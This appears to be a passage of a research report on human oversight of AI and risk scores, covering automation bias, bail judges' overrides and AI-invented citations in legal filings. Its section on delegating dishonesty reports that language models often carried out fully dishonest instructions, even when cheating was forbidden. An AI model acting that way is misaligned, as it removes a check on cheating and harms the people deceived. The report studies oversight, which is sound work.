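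An accurate risk score can also change decisions in ways its designers did not intend. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked 2,140 laypeople to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or granting government home-improvement loans. Both decisions involve more than risk, since detention deprives a defendant of liberty and a refused loan may leave a house in disrepair. Seeing a risk score made participants' predictions more accurate, but it also changed how much weight they gave to risk. In the pretrial task, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan task, they became more cautious and granted 8.3% less aid. A reviewer who checks only whether the score is correct would miss this effect. Judges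 may respond differently, because they have training and experience that these participants lacked.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. One AI was programmed for fairness and the other was a generic system that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

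One reason could be that discrimination is hard for a reviewer to see in a single case. A recommendation to hire one qualified applicant over another may look reasonable each time, even when the system favours men across a thousand such choices. The pattern shows up only when the agency compares results across groups.

### Delegating dishonesty

The experiments so far gave participants no obvious reason to want a wrong answer. Some people who delegate do benefit from one, such as a taxpayer whose software understates their income. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied this with a die-rolling game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants earned more money for reporting higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

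Other participants had a machine report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About three-quarters stayed honest when they had to write explicit rules, such as which number to report for each roll. Only 12% to 16% stayed honest when they just had to set a general goal on a scale from accuracy to profit. These participants never had to write an instruction to lie, which probably made cheating feel less like their own act. The effect persisted when people were required to delegate instead of choosing to.

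Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions in ordinary language for either a human agent or a language model. Participants did not always ask the model to cheat more often than they asked the human. The main difference was that language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Explicitly forbidding the specific kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

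A human subordinate who refuses an improper order is a check on the person who gives it. Replacing the subordinate with a compliant program removes that check, and nobody may notice. The stakes in these games were small and the players anonymous, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often officials or lawyers would cheat. But the difference in results between explicit rules and general goals suggests that an organisation should make managers specify what a system may do, since a target such as "cut improper payments by 20%" lets them avoid asking how the system meets it.

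### Law students working with AI

Trials of AI in legal work have measured its benefits more often than its errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial in which Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave some of 59 law students access to the language model GPT-4 for drafting assignments. GPT-4 made them much faster but changed the quality of their work little or not at all. In another 2024 trial, with 206 law students, Nielsen and colleagues found that AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. AI summaries of complaints improved neither speed nor quality.

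Later tools have also improved quality. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, randomly assigned 127 law students to do legal tasks with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that retrieves real sources before it answers. o1-preview was an early reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before responding. Both tools improved work quality and raised productivity on five of the six tasks, by 34% to 140% with o1-preview and by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI. Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some hallucinations. Students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as those using no AI.

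The two tools raised productivity by similar amounts but hallucinated at different rates. A law firm that measured only speed and general quality might see no reason to prefer either. Newer models hallucinate less than o1-preview did, but a student who passes on an invented case from a weaker model may also pass on one from a better model.

Worledge and colleagues studied a more limited task in which a reviewer can check the machine quickly. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, which lets the plaintiff win without a trial. Court staff must still verify that the request meets the legal requirements. In debt cases, for example, the debt must not be too old and the plaintiff must prove that it owns the debt. The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each requirement and cites the exact quotation or table in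 the court file. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and had each review 12 real cases, about half of them with the assistant.

Across the seven requirements, students with the assistant were on average 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster than students working alone. Students alone were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone about 93%, and students with the assistant about 94%. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. Most of the gain over unaided students therefore came from the assistant, and human review may have added only about a percentage point.

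The students still caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but in a few cases they accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement that unaided students had judged correctly. Correct advice helped in more cases than wrong advice hurt. The assistant saved the most time on requirements that take long searches through a file, such as finding the date of the last payment, because a cited quotation lets the reader check in seconds what would take minutes to find. The cost-of-checking model predicts this result. It may also explain why summaries helped so little in the earlier trial, since checking a summary means reading most of the document.

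### Why the results differ

Researchers use the term "automation bias" for two different comparisons. Skitka compared students who had a machine's help with students who had none, while Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared advice from a machine with the same advice from a person. If 40% of people follow wrong advice from an algorithm and 40% follow it from an expert, the second comparison shows no automation bias, even though 40% of the decisions are wrong. The right comparison depends on what the machine replaces. The second suits an office that replaces a human adviser with a program, because the office needs to know whether its staff will defer to the program more. A lawyer who used to read every case and now reads a chatbot's summaries is closer to the situation Skitka studied.

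The studies also differ in their participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all of which used experts doing tasks that matched their work. Many of the studies that found it paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and these workers earn more by finishing quickly. The few that used experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence. This count ignores the size of each study, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

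Some experts follow wrong advice in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. Language models can have the same effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnostic cases with ChatGPT's advice. Those who saw advice with deliberate errors in some cases averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those who saw only correct advice.

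Ease of checking might explain these results better than expertise does. A radiologist who doubts a suggestion has to repeat a difficult judgment, while a law student who doubts a date can read the highlighted line. An experiment could test this by giving experts and novices the same wrong advice, with and without a citation that exposes the error. If experts without the citation still did much better than novices with it, expertise would be the more important factor.

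Military training may reduce the tendency to follow wrong advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier images, where they could verify the answer themselves, members of the public switched to follow wrong AI advice about 18% of the time and cadets about 8%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and experience with AI. (The paper's headline figures of 9.0% and 3.9% are lower because they also count trials with correct advice.)

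The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the adviser was. They changed 8.5% of their answers after advice from a source described as extensively tested, and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing. The public changed 11.7% and 11.4%. Neither group responded very differently to the AI than to the human analyst. Kahn and colleagues think the academy's teaching about AI may explain the cadets' better judgment, but the cadets also did better in practice rounds and took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. People were not randomly assigned to attend West Point, so the difference may also reflect the kind of person who enters the academy.

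People can also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Judging by the number of trials, that figure seems to include people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice, so it probably overstates distrust of the AI.

A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, concluded that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. This supports the models in which reviewers check less as the machine improves. Experimenters usually make their machines err often so that they have enough errors to measure. In the aircraft-recognition task, half of the advice was wrong by design. People may be much less watchful with a program that errs once in 200 cases,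 so such experiments could underestimate the share of errors that reviewers miss in an office.

### Remedies

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online participants, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested answers, some of them wrong. Some participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. Taken together, these "cognitive forcing" designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than when they were simply shown the suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed some wrong ones. Participants least liked the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

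Deciding first may also explain why so few people changed their answers in Kahn and colleagues' experiment, where everyone had to commit before seeing any advice. But a caseworker who must decide every file independently before seeing the program's advice spends about as much time as before, so the agency loses most of the time saving that led it to buy the program. It could keep part of that saving by requiring a first decision only on proposed refusals, or on a random sample of files.

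Worledge and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations of a model's reasoning made people rely more on wrong recommendations, perhaps because a fluent explanation sounds convincing whether or not it is true. A language model's explanation may also not describe how the model reached its answer. Explanations that point to evidence have done better, since they help readers check the answer rather than just giving them reasons to accept it.

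Simple reminders have performed poorly. In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka added the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions for half the participants, and told a third of them during training that they must check every instruction. Neither change significantly reduced errors. Different training, which explained automation bias and how to avoid it, cut the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six (43%), but did not help them notice events the aid had missed. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' experiment had also been trained to use AI and assess its output critically, but wrong advice still lowered their scores.

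Adding a second person did not help either. In half of Skitka's sessions, two students were both responsible for monitoring the instruments, and these pairs made about as many errors as students working alone. The second student also had to solve arithmetic problems, as a co-pilot has other duties. Requiring two officials to sign a benefits decision may offer just as little protection if each assumes the other has checked it.

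Results on accountability are mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. But telling professional pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect (Mosier, Skitka and Heers, 1998). Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. Perhaps pilots already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter can add little. Careful pilots may also be more likely to describe themselves as accountable.

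Some of the pilots also remembered seeing instrument readings that had not been there. An agency that asks reviewers to certify that they checked a file could therefore receive honest but false answers. A record of which documents a reviewer opened would be better evidence, although it would not prove that the reviewer understood them.

In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) cites an online experiment in which participants failed to spot and correct wrong algorithmic advice. Walter argues that regulators should rely on human monitors only in cases where monitoring has been proven to prevent harm. The experiments on remedies support that caution, because a measure that worked for students did not always work for professionals.

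### From the laboratory to a caseload

Most experiments give people more time than their jobs would. Worledge and colleagues estimate that research attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment. The law students had ten minutes, and the research assistants who prepared the correct answers took 14 minutes on average. The students also worked from an explicit checklist, which the court does not routinely use.

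Those conditions may have mattered more than the AI did. The court had approved all 92 requests in a random sample, including six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. In the experiment, students without AI rejected 8 of 11 cases with such defects, and students with AI rejected 9. The samples are tiny and the cases were not identical, but the court might catch many of these errors just by giving its staff a checklist and more time. The AI might still help more under a four-minute limit than it did in the experiment, because unaided reviewers would have less time to search the files. But Worledge and colleagues note that the time savings could shrink if everyone used the full four minutes.

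When the workload is larger, reviewers have to choose what to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Others preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or focus on borderline grades. These were design workshops without a control group, so they do not show which approach catches more errors. But checking a small sample thoroughly may work better than glancing at everything, provided somebody can correct the rest when the sample reveals a fault.

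Ordinary offices also have pressures that experimenters leave out. A student can reject the computer's advice without having to explain the decision to a manager, missing a weekly target or worrying about a complaint. A caseworker may have stronger reasons to be careful, because a family's income depends on the decision, but also stronger reasons to agree with the program. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Time on the job may also matter, since most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, while a caseworker may need months with a program to learn that it is usually right and stop checking it.

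## What happens when judges can overrule a risk score

Many American judges see a computed risk score before they set bail, and they are free to reject it. Court records therefore show how people use a formal override in real cases, where a mistake can keep a harmless person in jail or release a dangerous one.

### How a score reaches a judge

Soon after an arrest, a judge or court commissioner decides whether to release the person while the case is pending. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court, and cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving jail.

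The county uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a raised risk of violence. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge may accept, modify or ignore the recommendation (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). The judge also has a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the lawyers may describe the person's job, family and ties to the area.

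In a harsh override, a judge sets cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond. In a lenient override, the judge allows a signature bond when the recommendation was cash bail. Judges don't need anyone's permission to do either. PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing at which the prosecution wanted $300 in cash. The presiding official called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment."

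### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County and Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a randomised trial of the PSA. Court staff calculated it for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk issued the numbers in order, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case joined. The first analyses covered 1,891 people arrested during the trial's first 12 months.

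Staff had calculated every recommendation, including those the judges never saw. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) could therefore count how often judges' decisions differed from those unseen recommendations in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| Judge's decision | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Signature bond against a recommendation of cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
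| Cash bail against a recommendation of a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The decisions of judges who saw the PSA agreed with it three-quarters of the time, compared with 70% for judges who had not seen it, so deference seems to explain little of the agreement. Showing judges the PSA led to a net change in about one decision in 18.

It is harder to tell whether those changes were improvements. The researchers treated two kinds of decision as mistakes: giving a signature bond to someone who then missed court or committed a crime, and setting cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. They could identify the first kind from court records but not the second, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would otherwise have done.

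Randomisation lets researchers measure the change in judges' mistakes without knowing how many they made. Suppose that 700 of every 1,000 arrestees would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows the real figure, but it should be about the same in both halves of the trial. If judges without the PSA give signature bonds to 520 of these people and judges with it give them to 530, unnecessary bail has fallen by ten cases. The fall would also be ten if the true figure were 600.

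In Imai and colleagues' data, 494 of the 943 arrestees whose judges did not have the PSA (52.4%) received a signature bond and committed no new crime. When judges had the PSA, the figure was 503 of 948 (53.1%), so unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The share of arrestees who received a signature bond and then committed a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Chance could easily produce differences this small, and Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, found no significant improvement on any of the three risks.

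The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the county had followed the PSA alone. No group in the trial was handled that way, so they could calculate only a range, but it was narrow enough to show that the PSA would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judges did. Whether the PSA would have been worse overall depends on how bad unnecessary bail is compared with a missed court date or a new crime. For missed court dates, the judges were clearly better only if one unnecessary bail decision counted at least 1.63 times as much as one missed date. For violent crime, they were clearly better even if unnecessary bail counted only 0.35 times as much as a violent offence. Below those weights, the data were inconclusive. The PSA was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried.

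*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the whole trial, found larger changes among people with high scores. Among those who scored 5 on new criminal activity, 45% were given signature bonds when the judge saw the PSA, compared with 58% when the judge did not. Yet 28% of all arrestees in the PSA group had new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

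Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores separated risky from safe people poorly, and cash bail seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of arrestees. The second explanation also exposes a weakness in the accuracy measure, which counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even if that person would pay the bail and offend anyway.

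The county adopted the PSA before these results were available. In a memo, Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report. The adoption was easy to reverse because judges were still making the decisions.

### Influence that fades

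A tool's influence can also fade after its introduction. When Travis County, Texas, introduced risk scores overnight, releases without a financial condition rose by 6.5% and pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, as Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2025) report in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*. Neither effect lasted more than two months. Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky similarly found that judges moved towards the tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their old habits.

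The judges in both places kept their power to decide. They may have found the scores uninformative, or they may have returned to their routines, and it is impossible to tell which from their decisions alone. Either way, a two-month pilot in Travis County would have misled people about the tool's lasting effect.

Judges may also follow a recommendation for reasons other than the information it provides about risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even though the predictions of risk did not. Consistent with the model of shifted blame, Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging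 to the judge, who can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime.

Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, rather than override them, just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed.

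### Judges who do worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on overrides. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations. Because recommendations to release were far more common, harsh overrides were about as numerous as lenient ones.

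A judge who detains more people than the algorithm recommends may be a poor judge of risk or may just be more cautious. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how often the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again, and compared that with the rate among the people the judge released. They had no outcomes for people who stayed in jail, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers used those judges' cases to estimate how similar defendants would have behaved if other judges had released them.

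About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and on average their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The paper also estimates that 69% did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. That figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much firmer, and it held up under several other estimation methods.

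The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. To find out what they did differently, Angelova and colleagues put every judge with at least a 90% probability of trailing the algorithm in one group and the rest in another. The two groups overrode about equally often, and for defendants with similar records. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have:

- **Weak clues.** The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They gave too little weight to aggravating factors noted by pretrial staff, which did predict it.
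- **Unrelated events.** After a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts. The better judges' rate did not change significantly.
- **Conditions of release.** The weaker judges set monetary bail more often. The better judges more often required supervision or treatment for addiction, and in a survey they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances.

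Years of experience and political affiliation did not predict which group a judge belonged to, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges. The use of treatment fits advice from Policy Research Associates that judges should not override a score because of a defendant's mental illness or addiction, but should use that information to arrange support. If supervision and treatment prevented some misconduct, the better judges may have succeeded partly because of these measures, and not only because they chose well whom to release.

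These findings seem to contradict those from Dane County, where the judges did better than the tool. One reason is that the studies compare judges with tools differently. A tool can rank defendants well but recommend bail for too many of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues would count that severity against the tool, while Angelova and colleagues remove its effect by holding the release rate fixed. The city's scores also predicted misconduct well, while Dane County's predicted it poorly. And judges in Dane County heard from lawyers, while those in the city usually decided from a written report before a video hearing of less than five minutes. An override is more likely to help when the person making it has relevant information that the tool lacks.

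### Race

Overrides can widen racial disparities even when the score does not include race. In a 2019 study of Kentucky, Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates after an unrelated violent arrest fell especially sharply for non-white defendants, by 10 percentage points. The weaker judges also reported in the survey that they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

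Other overrides reduce racial disparities. Among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct, about a third of the city's judges produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, and more accurate judges also tended to be fairer. In Dane County, judges' leniency protected non-white arrestees, who would have faced considerably more unnecessary bail if judges had always followed the PSA. A court therefore has to examine harsh and lenient overrides separately for each group.

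### Values that the measures omit

A judge who overrides a score may be pursuing an aim that the study does not measure. Suppose a judge releases a single parent with a 20% risk of missing court and detains someone else with a 15% risk. At a fixed release rate, that choice counts as an error. But it may be reasonable if the law lets the judge consider how detention would affect the parent's children.

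Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in their city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. In case judges care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, they also weighted each offence by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. At least 74% of judges did worse within every group defined by race, age, education or seriousness of charge. Unmeasured aims are therefore unlikely to explain most of the judges' poor performance in that city, and aims that the law forbids would not excuse it.

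The objection is stronger in other settings. Wisconsin law required judges in Dane County to consider community ties as well as risk. Judges may pursue several aims at once when sentencing, and Angelova and colleagues accept that their method is hard to apply to sentencing. Even at bail hearings, the usual measure of new crime is a new arrest, which depends partly on where the police patrol. In such settings, a study can show that overrides increased misconduct, but whether they were mistakes depends on what else the judge was lawfully trying to achieve.

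### What an override rate can show

How often reviewers overrule a tool doesn't show whether human review works, although an agency may cite it as evidence. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and a reviewer overrides 100 of the 1,000, or 10%. If the reviewer picks exactly the wrong ones, no errors remain. Spread at random, the same number of overrides would correct about 10 errors and create about 90, raising the total from 100 to about 180.

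In the bail studies, the better and weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city had similar override rates, so the rate alone does not show how well a judge decides. A low rate is also hard to interpret, as with the Spanish police who nearly always followed the risk tool VioGén. Before an election, a low rate may also reflect fear of blame.

Reviewing only the overrides that visibly went wrong would make matters worse, because people can see when a released defendant commits a crime but not when a defendant was detained needlessly. A court that disciplined judges for visible failures would push them towards detention, whether or not their decisions became more accurate.

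A court that wants to let only its best judges override the score may not be able to identify them. Even with nearly 38,000 cases, Angelova and colleagues could not reliably rate most individual judges. Withholding the score in a random share of cases, as Dane County did, is more practical, because the court can then measure whether showing judges the score improves their decisions.

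## Invented sources in court filings and government reports

It is easier to prove that a source was invented than that a bail decision was wrong, and invented sources are some of the clearest evidence that professionals put their names on AI output without checking it. This evidence comes from court decisions about fake citations and from people who looked up the references in government reports.

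### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT for research because their firm's database subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the man's lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented.

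Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge credited with a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Castel found bad faith and penalised the lawyers for standing by the fake opinions as well as for failing to check them. A lawyer in 2023 could plausibly not have known that chatbots invent cases, but that is harder to believe of one who filed invented cases in 2026, after three years of publicity.

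### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began compiling a public database of such cases in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Most involve fake cases, but some involve false quotations or real cases that do not support the argument. Many of the entries from January 2026 record only a warning, not a sanction.

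*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Six weeks earlier, Vaquill, a legal data company, had found 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, where court records are easier to search. The US count rose from 11 decisions in 2023 to 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025, and 668 in the first seven months of 2026 (Langham, 2026, *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*).

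The worldwide count now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools.

Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported a total of 712 cases at the end of December 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database had 2,203 cases by October 2026, of which 1,264 were from 2026. That leaves 939 from earlier years, so the count for those years grew by 32% after the end of 2025. The third-quarter count would need to grow by only 23% to match the first quarter's. The fourth quarter's daily pace would need to more than double to match the first quarter's, but its count is also the least complete.

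The errors may also be getting harder to spot. Demir notes that in 933 of the 2,203 cases, someone cited a real authority for a point it does not support. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes or statements of law". To find such an error, a reader has to open the real case and compare it with the brief.

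Some of the people responsible work for the state. In Britain, a senior prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. The *Guardian*, quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), understood that the case came from an AI answer to an internet search. *England and Wales Courts* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a police officer who had Microsoft's Copilot write a victim's personal statement, telling it to aim for the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but dismissed the offender's application to challenge the four-year sentence.

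### Why the counts do not give an error rate

The number of cases in the database is roughly

F × p × d,

where F is the number of filings written with AI, p is the share of them that contain invented material, and d is the share of those that a court notices and writes about. Nobody knows any of the three. The US count rose 14-fold between 2024 and 2025. That could have happened without any change in p, if four times as many filings used AI and courts caught three and a half times as large a share of the bad ones.

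Both F and d have probably risen. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students and graduates in summer jobs at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Judges who have read about *Mata* are more likely to look up a case they do not recognise.

Trackers also count different things. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 British cases by October 2026, including suspected ones. Bot Mutiny reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026. The two totals do not contradict each other, because the Bureau's search covered one year and included other problems with AI tools.

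Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented American cases with some 40 million cases filed in the country since January 2023, or one in 41,000. This ratio does not measure the risk of using AI, because the 40 million include every case in which nobody used AI and the 955 exclude every fake that nobody caught. Courts do not always investigate their suspicions. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas issued a warning without establishing whether the plaintiff's brief contained invented material. Charlotin then ran the brief through checking software and found at least two hallucinations.

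A court system could measure the share of filings that contain fake citations by checking every citation in a random sample of filings from each year. The sample should include years before ChatGPT, because lawyers made citation errors then too. A confidential survey of the filers could show how many had used AI.

### Who gets caught

Most of the people caught citing invented sources in court filings have no lawyer. Vaquill counted 885 US entries for people representing themselves and 587 involving lawyers. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) points out that people without lawyers also lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent a case. In Canada, the free database CanLII holds most court opinions, so a judge can reasonably expect anyone to check whether a case exists.

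Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* analyzes 114 US cases, decided between June 2023 and October 2025, in which the court or the opposing side attributed errors in a lawyer's filing to AI. Of the 129 firms and offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. The lawyer represented the plaintiff in 56% of cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 cases identified the AI tool. Of these, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's AI tools, which are made for lawyers.

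Plaintiffs' lawyers often take a share of the winnings instead of charging by the hour, so they pay for their own checking. The cost-of-checking model predicts their prominence in these figures. But the figures do not show that small firms are more careless, because small firms are common and nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files. Large firms may use AI just as freely and have staff who catch invented sources before filing.

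Lawyers caught citing invented sources often say they lacked time. Pfefferkorn describes heavy caseloads, illness, caring for relatives and misplaced trust in co-counsel or assistants, and found that many lawyers had not understood that the AI tools could be wrong. These explanations are weak evidence of what happened, because the lawyers gave them while facing punishment. In Colorado, for example, a lawyer discovered the invented sources before a hearing, kept quiet, and then falsely blamed an intern.

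### How often legal research tools are wrong

Companies that sell legal research tools have promised to solve the problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a database of real law and then gives the text it finds to a language model. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh 2025) tested three such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and Westlaw's tool answered 42% accurately.

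Those figures include answers that misstate the law or cite a real source that does not support them, so they are not rates of invented cases. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) repeats an example in which Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.

The tools tested are also old. In LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin praises the study but criticises people who still cite it against the companies' current products. But newer products have had problems too. In April 2026 another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, dealt with a lawyer who admitted using CoCounsel, a later tool from Thomson Reuters.

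Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested newer Westlaw and Lexis+ AI features that compare the law of all 50 states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, using a compilation by US Department of Labor lawyers as the answer key. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering "yes" to every question would have scored 50%. Half of the laws that Westlaw's tool reported were not in the key, and Lexis+ AI missed about 70% of the laws that were in it.

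The commercial tools may be better than these scores suggest. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the background information they gave it. The government lawyers' answer key also missed some laws. When Afane and colleagues corrected for these omissions in scoring a research tool that some of them had helped develop, its accuracy rose from 83% to 92%. They did not make the same correction for the commercial tools.

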